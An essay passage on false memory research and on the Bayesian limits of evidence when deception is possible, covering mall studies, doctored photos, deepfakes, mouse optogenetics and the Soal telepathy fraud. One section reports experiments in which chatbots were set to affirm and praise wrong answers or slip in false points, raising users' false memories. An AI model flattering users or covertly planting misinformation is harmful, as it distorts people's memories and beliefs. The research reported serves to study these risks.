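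These results suggest that someone who suspects a deception may be able to discard a false memory by asking herself where it came from, without any outside evidence. But most of Murphy's participants gave up their belief because a trustworthy person told them to, just as they had accepted it because they thought their mother had vouched for it. They could check the explanation by phoning their mother. A deceiver who can impersonate the mother could confirm the false story instead, and he might also be able to convince someone that a real memory is false.

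### How much a prompted memory is worth

Murphy's participants tried to recall true events and an invented one, so their results roughly show how strongly a memory supports an event after this kind of prompting. Coders found a full memory for 61 per cent of the true events and 8 per cent of the invented ones, so a full memory was about 7.5 times as likely if the event was real. If someone initially thinks an event is equally likely to be real or invented by a researcher, a full memory should raise the probability that it happened to about 88 per cent.

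Partial memories are much less useful. By the second interview, coders found one for 27 per cent of both the true and the invented events. The likelihood ratio is one, so a partial memory gave no indication of whether the event was real. The participants' own answers fall in between. They said they remembered 75 per cent of the true events and 14 per cent of the invented ones, a ratio of about five.

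These ratios apply only to events like the ones in this study, after the same kind of pressure. A more determined deceiver would presumably push them closer to one. Psychologists disagree about whether the experiments are weak or strong versions of what he could do, so it is unclear how much closer.

Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) argue in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that the experiments use weak suggestion compared with what can happen in therapy. A graduate student meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two, whereas a therapist might spend months encouraging a vulnerable client to find a buried trauma. The researchers also note that false memories tend to become richer over successive interviews, and expect more sessions to produce more of them.

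In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Andrews and Brewin (2016) reply that the experiments already use powerful suggestion, because participants think that a trusted relative has confirmed the event. Some experimenters also use doctored photographs. A therapist can suggest that an event happened, but can't claim to have witnessed it.

Both arguments suggest how a deceiver could go further. Like the experimenters, he could use a mother's supposed testimony, but he could also keep up the pressure for a year, which they can't do. He could also study the victim first and choose an event close to something that really happened to her. Oeberst's results suggest that pressure helps, since the more intensive interviews produced about twice as many false memories. But nobody knows whether the rate would keep rising with many more sessions. It rose with each stage of Murphy's study but stayed about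 the same from the booklet onwards in Loftus and Pickrell's.

Extra time might not give the deceiver much control over what the victim remembers. The 43 people in Murphy's study recalled few of the details they had read, and the person in Penneys added a navy skirt that nobody had suggested. As in Dennett's party game, the victim supplies much of the story herself. That makes the memory more convincing to her, but it is a problem if the deceiver needs her to remember an exact message from the sky.

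An extraordinary event would also be harder to suggest than a shopping trip, though not impossible. Nash and colleagues mention people who remember being abducted by aliens and to whom these memories feel entirely real. A giant that appeared to the whole world last Tuesday would be a poor choice of false memory, because the victim could ask anyone else whether they saw it. A deceiver who controlled only testimony would do better to suggest that a voice spoke to her once when she was five and alone in her room, because that fits what she knows about her childhood and nobody else could confirm or deny it.

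## Do edited images, chatbots or direct changes to brain cells make false memories easier to create?

The interviewers in the mall studies used only words. A deceiver with a fake photograph of the invented event might be more successful, since people often use photographs to check their memories.

For "A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies" (2002), Kimberley Wade and colleagues tested edited images on 20 students in New Zealand. A relative of each student supplied childhood snapshots and confirmed that the student had never ridden in a hot-air balloon. The researchers pasted the child and at least one family member into a picture of a balloon ride and put it among three genuine photographs. Over one to two weeks, an interviewer questioned each student three times about the pictured events. Students who couldn't remember the balloon ride closed their eyes and pictured the weather, who was with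 them and the view over the side. They also took the pictures home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

By the third interview, ten of the 20 remembered something about the ride, four clearly and six partially. One student who had no memory of it at first later described a Saturday ride that cost ten dollars, and was fairly sure that their mother had stayed on the ground to take the photograph. The picture couldn't have shown that, so the student had apparently worked out who must have been holding the camera.

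People with some memory of the ride were on average only 44.5 per cent confident that it had happened, compared with 91 per cent for the real events they remembered. With so few students, the true rate of false memories could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Scandinavia (*Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*), and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event.

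People are easily wrong about their childhood, but doctored video can also change what they believe about events from the same day. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) had people play a computer gambling game, then falsely accused them of cheating. The researchers told everyone that a video proved it, and showed half of them a doctored one. Those who saw the video confessed with less resistance and were more likely to believe that they had cheated. They also tended to invent more details about what they had done.

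Wade's team then tried to get people to testify against someone else, in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (2009). Each participant played the game beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and did not cheat. The researchers later asked participants to sign a statement that they had witnessed the partner cheating, and warned that the statement could lead to disciplinary action. According to Live Science's *Fake Videos Alter Perception of Reality*, nearly 40 per cent of those who had watched a doctored video signed at once, and another 10 per cent signed when asked again. About 10 per cent of those who had only heard that a video existed signed, as did 5 per cent of those who had heard only the accusation.

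The University of Warwick described this as almost half of people believing the video over what they had seen themselves, which is more than the result shows. Participants were busy with their own game and could easily have missed something their partner did, so some may have signed because they trusted the video. The whole experiment had 60 people, so half of the video group was probably about ten. Still, a deceiver who only needs a signed statement might not care whether the witness remembers anything.

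### Pictures compared with words

Wade's first experiment couldn't show that the photograph caused the false memories, because every student saw it. In "Actually, a Picture Is Worth Less Than 45 Words" (2005), Maryanne Garry and Wade gave some people the fake balloon photograph and others a short written account of the same ride. Murphy, Ching and colleagues report in *Face/Off* (2023) that 80 per cent of those who read the account formed a false memory, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the photograph.

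One explanation is that a photograph leaves less to imagine. Someone who only reads about a balloon ride has to picture the basket and the fields herself, and she may later mistake those mental images for memories. A photograph also gives a viewer more details to reject, such as a coat she never owned.

A real photograph can make a false story more likely to produce a false memory. In an experiment described by The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, researchers told people a false story about a school prank with Slime, a gooey toy. The story alone produced false memories in 23 per cent of them. When the researchers also provided a real class photograph from the right year, the rate rose to 65 per cent. The photograph didn't show the prank, but it gave people real faces to imagine in it. A deceiver might therefore be more successful using a real photograph with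 a false story than using a forged photograph.

Deepfakes are videos in which software has, for example, replaced one person's face with another's. Many writers have warned that they will be especially good at distorting memory. Gillian Murphy, who also led the Irish mall study, tested this in *Face/Off* with 436 people and a set of film remakes, some of them invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each remake and also watched a clip for half of them. The clips for invented remakes were deepfakes.

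Deepfake clips made no reliable difference to whether people "remembered" an invented remake. On average, 49 per cent did. For *The Matrix*, the rate was 39 per cent with the deepfake and 45 per cent with text alone. The 49 per cent includes people who said they had heard of the film but never seen it, so it overstates how many had anything like a memory. When the researchers warned participants that some of the films might be fake and asked how likely each was to be real, participants rated the invented films 30 out of 100 on average and the real ones 66.

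Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies and found only two that tested memory. In neither did deepfakes clearly distort memory more than text did. Murphy worked on both studies and on the review, so other groups still need to test the finding. None of the 22 studies checked whether the effects lasted.

### A chatbot that praises wrong answers

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, gave a first demonstration that a conversation with a chatbot can distort memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), they showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop, then randomly divided the participants into four groups.

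One group went straight to a memory test. Another first filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot. The fourth got them from a generative chatbot, which wrote its own replies and had instructions to agree with every answer. If someone said there had been a camera, the chatbot confirmed it, said the camera had probably filmed the robbers' car, and praised the person's attention to detail.

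The researchers tested everyone immediately and again a week later. The table gives the average number of false memories out of a possible five.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

At the first test, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as those who had answered no questions, and 1.7 times as many as those who had filled in the form. They were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the group with no questions. On average, they falsely remembered 1.82 of the five planted details, or 36.4 per cent. The paper at one point mistakenly describes this figure as the share of users who were misled.

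A week later, the chatbot group had about as many false memories as before, but the number in the group asked no questions had nearly doubled. The difference between the groups fell by about a third, from 1.28 to 0.82. Forgetting may have caused some of the new errors, since people who remember a video less well have to guess more.

The generative chatbot created more false memories than the scripted one, which suggests that its praise and elaboration made the difference. But Chan and colleagues didn't include a human interviewer, who could also praise wrong answers, so their experiment can't show that a chatbot is better than a person at creating false memories.

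Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by repeating a classic Loftus experiment, without AI. People watched a car accident and later read misleading statements from other witnesses about a traffic sign. When the test offered four possible answers and people bet points on their choice, the misleading statements still affected their answers, but less than in a simple two-answer test. So these experiments probably measure both some real change in memory and some willingness to go along with what others say. The test that followed the robbery video doesn't separate the two.

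Later studies have extended the MIT work, but there doesn't seem to be an independent repeat of it yet. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, gave 180 people a news-style article to read, on a subject such as elections in Thailand. Some then read an AI summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, and the AI was either honest or slipped in false points. The misleading chatbot caused the most false memories. The paper's abstract says that the misleading summary also increased them, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the researchers tested them straight away.

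People who talked to this misleading chatbot were less confident in their memories than those in the other groups that had used AI, whereas the chatbot in the robbery experiment had made people more confident. This may be because the robbery experiment's chatbot praised people for their answers, while this one mixed false statements into a discussion of something they had just read, which could have made them doubt themselves.

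In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to watch a 36-second robbery video and write a witness statement with GPT-4. For some of them, the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to ask open questions, as guidelines for interviewing witnesses recommend. Both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a later memory test. The instructions made no obvious difference, but with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. Nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the MIT results.

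### Edited versions of pictures people have seen

The MIT group also tested pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). The 200 participants looked through 24 images for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set, labelled as enhanced. For one group of 50, this set was identical to the first. For another 50, AI had edited half the images, for instance by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos made from either the original or the edited images. The researchers then asked everyone what had been in the *original* pictures.

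People who had seen the original images twice gave false answers about 19 per cent of the time on the 12 key images. The rate was 31 per cent for those who had seen edited images and 39 per cent, or 2.05 times the first group's rate, for those who had seen videos of edited images. The video group was also somewhat more confident in its false memories than the first group, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5.

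The second set made people's memories much weaker as evidence. When people who had seen the originals twice gave a definite answer, the odds that it was right were about 3.5 to 1 (66 per cent right against 19 per cent wrong). After the videos of edited images, the odds were only about 1.1 to 1 (44 per cent against 39 per cent), so a listener would have learned almost nothing about the original picture from a definite answer.

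The label "AI-enhanced image" did not prevent this, although it didn't describe what had changed. People had seen two very similar pictures within a few minutes and had to remember which one contained the soldiers. Johnson and Raye described this difficulty in remembering the source of a memory. The researchers didn't test anyone later, so nobody knows how long the confusion lasted.

People also lose track of sources when they work with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were worse at remembering where an idea and its text had come from if they had used the chatbot, especially when the chatbot had supplied only one of the two. They did not remember false events, but someone who forgets that a detail came from a chatbot may come to think she saw it herself.

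Most of these AI experiments measure wrong details in people's memories of something they really saw or read. For example, a witness who wrongly remembers a getaway car did see a robbery. Unlike the mall studies, none of the MIT experiments tried to make anyone remember a whole event that never happened.

A deceiver can also change beliefs without creating any false experience. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion seems to be much weaker when it is covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) found that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks moved people's views on an economic policy by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

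### Joining two memories in a mouse

Pictures and chatbots work through the victim's senses. In animals, researchers have changed memories by acting on brain cells directly. Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues did this in "Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus" (2013), using mice whose neurons they had genetically modified. In part of the hippocampus, a region that is essential for remembering places, any neuron that became active would start to make a protein that responds to light. A drug in the mice's food kept this system switched off until the researchers needed it. They then worked in four steps:

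1. They took the drug away and let a mouse explore a harmless box, A. The cells that were active in box A became sensitive to light.
2. They put the drug back in its food, so that no more cells would become sensitive.
3. The next day, they put the mouse in a different box, B. They gave it electric shocks to the feet while shining light into its brain to reactivate the cells from box A.
4. They returned it to box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to it.

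The mouse froze in box A, as frightened mice do. It did not freeze in the same way in a new third box, so it wasn't just generally nervous. Mice without the light-sensitive protein didn't show this fear.

The mouse really had been in box A and received shocks. The researchers only linked the two experiences, much as a woman might remember getting lost in a shop and feeling a panic that she had actually felt on a beach. They also had to tag the right cells while the mouse was in box A, so a deceiver using this method would need access to the victim's brain before she had the experiences he wanted to combine.

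### Learning without the experience

Gisella Vetere and colleagues removed this requirement in "Memory Formation in the Absence of Experience" (2019). A mouse normally learns to avoid a smell if it gets a shock whenever the smell is present. Vetere's team replaced both the smell and the shock with brain stimulation.

For the smell, they used light to activate the one kind of smell receptor cell that responds strongly to acetophenone, a chemical with a sweet, flowery scent. The fibres from these cells come together at particular spots near the front of the brain, so the researchers knew where to aim. For the shock, they stimulated a pathway that normally signals something unpleasant. Later they gave the mice a choice between real acetophenone and another smell. The mice avoided the acetophenone, although they had never smelled it or had a shock. When the researchers had stimulated a reward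 pathway instead, the mice preferred acetophenone.

This comes closer to what Descartes' demon could do, because what the mice had learned was not based on any outside event. But the method depends on smell receptors being wired in much the same way in every mouse. As with the artificial perceptions described earlier, nobody knows which cells to activate to create a memory of a churchyard or a giant.

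Wenchan Zhao and colleagues gave birds information about something they had never heard, in "Inception of Memories That Guide Vocal Learning in the Songbird" (2019). A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, usually his father, and then practises for weeks until he can sing it. The researchers raised young males without an adult to copy and used pulses of light to activate a connection between two brain areas that normally helps a young bird memorise a song. Birds given longer pulses sang longer syllables as adults.

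The pulses controlled only the timing, and each bird developed the rest of its song, including the melody, without a tutor's example.

### What an animal's behaviour can show

All these researchers tested memory by observing how long a mouse stayed still, which smell it avoided, or how a finch sang. This behavior is good evidence that the animals had learned something, but it doesn't show whether they also had a sense of remembering an event, which a false memory requires.

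People can learn from an event without remembering it. In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with severe amnesia whose hand he had once pricked with a pin hidden in his own. When he later reached for her hand, she pulled it away, but she couldn't remember the pinprick. An observer can't ask a mouse what it remembers, so if a mouse had pulled away in the same way, the observer might have concluded that it remembered being pricked.

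A mouse that freezes in box A might relive a shock there, or it might only feel afraid without knowing why. Vetere's mice might just have disliked the smell. The evidence from the finches is even weaker, because a bird can know how long a syllable should be without seeming to remember anyone singing it. The animals may have seemed to remember these events, but they would probably have behaved the same way if they hadn't.

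If direct changes to brain cells create only fear or preference, a deceiver could use them to make a witness dread the hills, but not to make her remember a giant standing over them. No researchers have written a false event directly into a person's brain and then asked what that person remembers.

### Reach, vividness and the loss of checks

Chatbots mainly make it possible to reach more people. Murphy's team needed human interviewers for each of its 123 participants, whereas a chatbot could question millions of people at once and return to each of them for months. That would make it practical to apply prolonged pressure, which memory implantation studies have never tried. It is unclear whether this would work. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot did little to change people's political views, but that chatbot was targeting opinions rather than memories, and it didn't ask people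 to imagine anything.

Edited pictures and videos can make a false memory more vivid, because they show the victim exactly what the deceiver wants her to remember. Suggestion alone does this badly, as people in the mall study recalled few of the details they had read. A deceiver who wanted a witness to remember particular words written across the sky would probably do better to show her a video of them than to ask her leading questions. The evidence doesn't show that pictures create whole false memories more often than stories do. But a forged photograph can also mislead someone who consults it to check her memory.

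A victim of either method can still check her memory. If she remembers the interview or video, she can ask herself whether the memory came from it, which helped some people in Oeberst's study discard their false memories. She can also look for another copy of the photograph or ask her mother.

Direct changes to brain cells could remove the first of these checks. If the deceiver implanted the memory while she slept, she would have no interview or forged picture to trace it back to. He could also give her a false memory of having already rung her mother. But he would not have changed what her mother knew, so her mother could still contradict the memory if she rang again.

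## Can any evidence establish an extraordinary claim when deception is possible?

Someone who calls her mother to check a memory relies on her mother's word. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume asked whether testimony could ever establish a miracle, which he defined as a violation of a law of nature. He concluded that it can't unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

Hume imagines a man who says he saw a dead person come back to life. He asks whether it is more likely that the man should "either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. Because this test covers honest mistakes as well as lies, a witness can apply it to her own experience. The woman who sees a giant in the sky can ask whether a real giant is more probable than a deception.

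Hume argued that false reports of miracles need no miracle to explain them, because people enjoy wonders and some will lie to promote a holy cause. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), discusses two of Hume's imaginary cases. If travellers from every country brought the same account of eight days of worldwide darkness in 1600, Hume would believe it. But if the whole court and parliament declared that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and then returned to rule for three years, he would conclude that she had faked her death.

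### Two witnesses who are wrong one time in ten

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace analysed testimony in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Two of his examples, which Earman works through, show that an event's improbability doesn't settle whether to believe a report of it.

In one example, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn containing one white ball and 999 black ones, putting it back each time. A witness reports the colour and is wrong one time in ten. In 10,000 draws, the white ball should come up about 10 times, and she will correctly report it about 9 times. A black ball should come up about 9,990 times, and she will wrongly call it white about 999 times. So only about 9 of her 1,008 reports of a white ball are true, or one in 112.

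The other example is a lottery with 1,000 tickets, again with a witness who is wrong one time in ten. In 10,000 draws, ticket 79 should win about 10 times, and she will report it correctly 9 times. She will make 999 mistakes about the other draws, but if those mistakes are spread evenly over all the wrong numbers, she will name 79 in only about one of them. So nine out of ten of her reports that 79 won are true, even though 79 was as unlikely to win as the white ball was to come up.

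This changes if the witness has what Laplace called "some interest in choosing 79". Suppose she has bet on that ticket and names it whenever she gives a false report. All 999 false reports now name 79, and the proportion of reports of 79 that are true falls to one in 112, as with the urn. Like this witness, a deceiver can aim for a particular extraordinary report, which random errors would rarely produce.

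### Mrs Stewart's card guessing

In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his probability textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes used the same reasoning to explain why a very impressive telepathy experiment didn't convince him.

The figures come from a 1954 book by Samuel Soal, a mathematician at London University, and his colleague Frederick Bateman. They had tested a woman called Gloria Stewart, who tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Someone guessing blindly would be right one time in five. As *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of Jaynes's chapter, reports, she made 37,100 guesses, so by chance she should have got about 7,420 right. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a total usually strays from its average, is:

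√(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 77

Mrs Stewart got 9,410 right, or 25.4 per cent. That is 1,990 more than expected, or 25.8 standard deviations.

If her true success rate was 25.4 per cent, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits is about 0.005. If she was only guessing, it is about 3 × 10<sup>−139</sup>. The likelihood ratio of telepathy to chance is therefore about 10<sup>136</sup>. Someone who considered only these two explanations, and didn't think telepathy especially unlikely beforehand, would now give telepathy a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

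But there are other explanations. Someone might have recorded the guesses wrongly, or Mrs Stewart might have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. The researchers might have left out her bad days, or made up the whole experiment. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

With three hypotheses, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(M | E) = P(M) P(E | M) / [P(M) P(E | M) + P(C) P(E | C) + P(D) P(E | D)]

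Here M is the marvel (telepathy, in this case), C is chance, D is deception and E is the observation. P(M) is the prior probability of the marvel, P(E | M) is the probability of the observation if the marvel is real, and P(M | E) is the posterior probability of the marvel.

Since P(E | C) is only about 10<sup>−139</sup>, the term for chance is negligible, which leaves:

P(M | E) ≈ P(M) P(E | M) / [P(M) P(E | M) + P(D) P(E | D)]

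Chance no longer appears in this formula. If Soal had reported another 37,100 trials with the same success rate, the likelihood ratio against chance would have risen to about 10<sup>272</sup>. But telepathy would have become no more probable relative to deception if a cheat could produce the second set of results as easily as the first.

Jaynes assumed that deception could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. Neither explanation predicts exactly 9,410 hits, so the exact figure does little to support either one. A cheat could have chosen any score, and Jaynes chose telepathy's hit rate of 25.4 per cent to fit the result.

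Jaynes put the prior odds of telepathy at about one in ten billion. He could think of perhaps a hundred kinds of deception, each of which he considered more likely than telepathy. He concluded that "this kind of experiment can never convince me". More sensational data would only make him surer of deception, because they would rule out chance more firmly. Laplace had noticed that people who tell of miracles likewise make educated listeners more likely to suspect error or lies.

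### What Soal did to his records

Soal's experiments had seemed unusually secure. After each session with Basil Shackleton, Soal's other star subject, the researchers copied the score sheets by hand and posted the copies to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, with witnesses present. In 1944 Broad published a paper presenting the results as experimental proof of telepathy.

The case against Soal took decades to build. Scott (1988) recounts in *S.G. Soal* that a participant, Gretl Albert, had reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives during an experiment. Soal kept her report out of print until 1960 by threatening to sue for libel. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical signs of such changes in three of the 40 sessions, including the one Albert had described.

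In 1978 Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long sequences of target digits. Some of the repeats had extra digits inserted, and these were nearly always hits. When the extra digits were removed, the scores fell to chance, according to *The ESP Experiments of Soal*. Markwick found this evidence in the copies that had been sent to Broad as a precaution against fraud.

These findings were about Shackleton's results; the evidence about Mrs Stewart's came later. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes what Markwick and Donald West published in 2018. Most of the surviving score sheets were altered copies. Soal had dated some of them 1950 and then corrected the year to 1940. When researchers showed Bateman one copy, he said his signature on it was a forgery. On the sheets that seemed original, some of the digits that produced hits differed in ink or alignment from those around them.

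Markwick thinks Soal left some target digits faint or easy to change, then swapped Mrs Stewart's guess sheets for false ones during the sessions. Mrs Stewart seems to have been a victim of the fraud. No one can now tell whether any of her scores were genuine.

This supports Jaynes's judgement about the experiment, but it doesn't show that telepathy is impossible. If the data are worthless, the probability of telepathy returns to roughly what it was before the experiment. One case also can't show how common fraud is. Scott reports that parapsychologists pointed to frauds in other sciences that had not discredited those sciences as a whole. He replied that in parapsychology, whether the effect exists is itself in question, and that every other experiment had weaker controls than Soal's.

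### The ceiling

Suppose a marvel has a prior of 10<sup>−12</sup> and deception has a prior of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Someone then observes something that chance could not produce, but which is certain to occur if either the marvel or the deception is real. The posterior probability of the marvel is:

10<sup>−12</sup> / (10<sup>−12</sup> + 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

The observation has made the extraordinary claim a million times more probable, but the claim's probability is still only about one in a million. A more spectacular observation won't raise it further if a deceiver would be just as certain to produce that observation.

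Now suppose that a deceiver would produce this observation only one time in 1,000. The posterior becomes:

10<sup>−12</sup> / (10<sup>−12</sup> + 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>

The marvel now has a probability of about one in 1,000. The table shows how that probability changes as the observation becomes harder to attribute to deception.

| How often a deceiver would produce the observation | Posterior probability of the marvel |
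|---|---|
| Always | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 time in 1,000,000,000 | About 999 in 1,000 |

Since P(E | M) can't be more than 1, there is a ceiling on the odds of the marvel against deception:

highest possible odds = P(M) / [P(D) × P(E | D)]

The denominator of this fraction is the prior probability that a deceiver exists and produces this particular observation. The marvel's probability can exceed one half only if this prior is smaller than the marvel's own. Earman reaches a similar result for testimony. If a miracle has a prior of 10<sup>−20</sup>, a witness can't make it credible if the chance of her reporting it falsely is substantially greater than 10<sup>−20</sup>.

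The ceiling therefore depends on what a deceiver could show and what he would choose to show. A crew could project a giant onto the clouds but could not move the moon. A more powerful deceiver might be able to do both but have no reason to move the moon.

Unusual details raise the limit on how strongly evidence can support a claim only if they are less likely in a deception than in the real thing. A hoaxer could have given the giant a beard, a crown or a spear, so he was fairly unlikely to choose a spear. But a real giant might not have carried a spear either. If a fake giant and a real one are equally likely to have a spear, the spear makes no difference.

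Nobody can confidently say that a prior is 10<sup>−12</sup> rather than 10<sup>−10</sup>. Jaynes thought people have a feel only for probabilities fairly close to even. For more extreme ones, he recommended the statistician I. J. Good's method of imagining how much evidence it would take to leave you completely unsure. The figures in the table are only illustrations, but the formula holds for any priors.

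### An advocate who can make a case for anything

Suppose a barrister can make a compelling case for 90 per cent of the true claims she argues and 30 per cent of the false ones. A compelling case from her then has a likelihood ratio of three, so a juror who starts at even odds should end up 75 per cent sure that her claim is true.

After years of practice, she can make an equally compelling case for 90 per cent of the false claims. The likelihood ratio is now one, so the juror should stay at 50 per cent. Her speeches are now more persuasive on average, but a compelling one no longer indicates whether she is right.

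The juror may still feel convinced. Hume warned that eloquence at its height "leaves little room for reason or reflection". If she knows how good the barrister is, she has to disregard that feeling, which is hard. An agent who could give her any experience it chose would pose the same problem for what she sees and hears, because how real an experience seemed would not help her tell whether it was true.

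The juror can still learn from statements that a barrister would normally be unwilling to make. If a defence barrister admits that her client was at the scene, he probably was, because the admission hurts her case. But the juror has to know what the barrister wants, since a clever barrister might concede a small point to seem honest about a larger one.

### A prior that no experience can overcome

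If a claim's prior probability is low enough, nothing a person could experience would make her believe it. *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this problem with a story in which a stranger tears open the sky but still can't convince his listener that five dollars will save a googolplex (10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup>) lives.

The listener gives the promise a prior of about one in a googolplex because, if he multiplied the lives at stake by any ordinary small probability, the stranger's offer would outweigh everything else he could do with his money. A stranger can promise an enormous number of lives in a few words, so the size of a promise can grow much faster than its plausibility shrinks. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to justify a much lower prior. In a world with a googolplex people, hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so each person should think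 it extremely unlikely that she is. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

Evidence can be measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds takes on the order of a googol bits, and the listener says no sensory experience could contain that much evidence.

Yudkowsky's second argument is about faults in his own brain. There is always some chance that his neurons will rearrange themselves so that he seems to see the evidence when the claim is false. If that chance is *f*, the evidence can't have a likelihood ratio above 1/*f*. He puts the limit for a century of experience at 10 to the power 10<sup>26</sup> "at the absurdly most", assuming a million bits a second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. Those figures give a smaller limit, about 10 to the power 4 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but both are tiny compared with a googolplex.

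The practical limit is much lower, because a fault in the brain usually affects many bits at once. For example, someone who hallucinates may see a whole figure. If one person in a billion had a fault that would make her see a giant in the sky this morning, seeing one could multiply the odds of a real giant by at most a billion.

One objection is that a single bit can carry any likelihood ratio. Suppose a light is certain to come on if a claim is true and has a one-in-a-googolplex chance of coming on if it is false. Seeing the light would then be enough to overcome the listener's prior. This is correct and defeats his first argument, because the amount of data a person receives doesn't limit how strong the evidence can be. But his second argument still holds, because he would have to be sure that no fault in the light, his eyes or his brain could make him see it come on by mistake. If the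 chance of such a fault is one in a trillion, the likelihood ratio can't be more than a trillion.

But the listener's prior leads to absurd conclusions. A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that fit all the observations of dark energy. He rejects them because, if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, and people alive today could affect whether that happened.

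Yudkowsky considers letting the listener pay the five dollars without believing the promise. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the promise is still almost certainly false, but the expected benefit is now about a billion lives. He finds this suspiciously clever and would question the prior instead. People with well-judged priors should almost never meet strong evidence for something they thought had a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup>. If they do, they should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior was wrong. He admits this breaks the strict rules of Bayesian reasoning, but he thinks that is acceptable because nobody can work out in advance everything their assumptions imply.

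Jaynes objected to a prior of zero for a similar reason. No amount of evidence could change it, which he called "too dogmatic". By contrast, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extreme confidence that the stranger is lying or mistaken is the most promising way to justify refusing to pay him.

The listener can doubt the promise without a prior as low as one in a googolplex, because a liar with these powers could tear the sky open just as easily. That doubt doesn't settle whether to pay. If the listener simply multiplied the probability by the number of lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a googolplex lives would be worth far more than five dollars.

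Questioning the prior won't necessarily get someone past the ceiling either. After seeing a giant, the witness might decide that she had badly underestimated the chance that giants exist. But she might also have underestimated the chance that somebody could fake one. If she raises both probabilities by the same factor, the odds of a real giant against a fake one stay the same.

Yudkowsky also warns that people can become permanent Muggles, whom no evidence could convince, without using such extreme numbers. Someone might start with a one-in-a-million chance that she is right about something important, and note that most people who believe such things are deluded. She then dismisses every argument in her favour because deluded people find their own arguments convincing too. Her mistake is not asking how often deluded people have evidence like hers. If they rarely do, the evidence should make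 her much more confident that she is right.

### How improbable things become believable

Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who knew Hume, pointed out in a 1767 reply to him that people constantly believe very improbable things on slight testimony, such as the unpredictable details of ordinary events. Mark Xu gives a modern example using his own name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at most about one in a million, but after he introduces himself, people would bet at 20 to 1 that the name is on his driving licence. His introduction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

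Price went further and claimed that, if a witness has no wish to deceive, the improbability of an event doesn't weaken her testimony. Earman uses the urn example to show that this is wrong, because honest mistakes about the colour are enough to make a report of the white ball unreliable. Xu's name is more like a lottery number, because someone who lied about his name could choose from thousands and would have no particular reason to choose that one. Price was right that a tiny prior doesn't prevent belief, but his everyday examples are things that hardly anyone would want to fake.

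Earman mainly objects to how Hume reasoned from experience. Hume thought that if a law had held in every case so far, that was a "proof" of it. Taken literally, this gives an exception a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. Physicists don't reason like this. They have observed vast numbers of protons without confirming that any has decayed, but they still spend money on experiments to look for decay.

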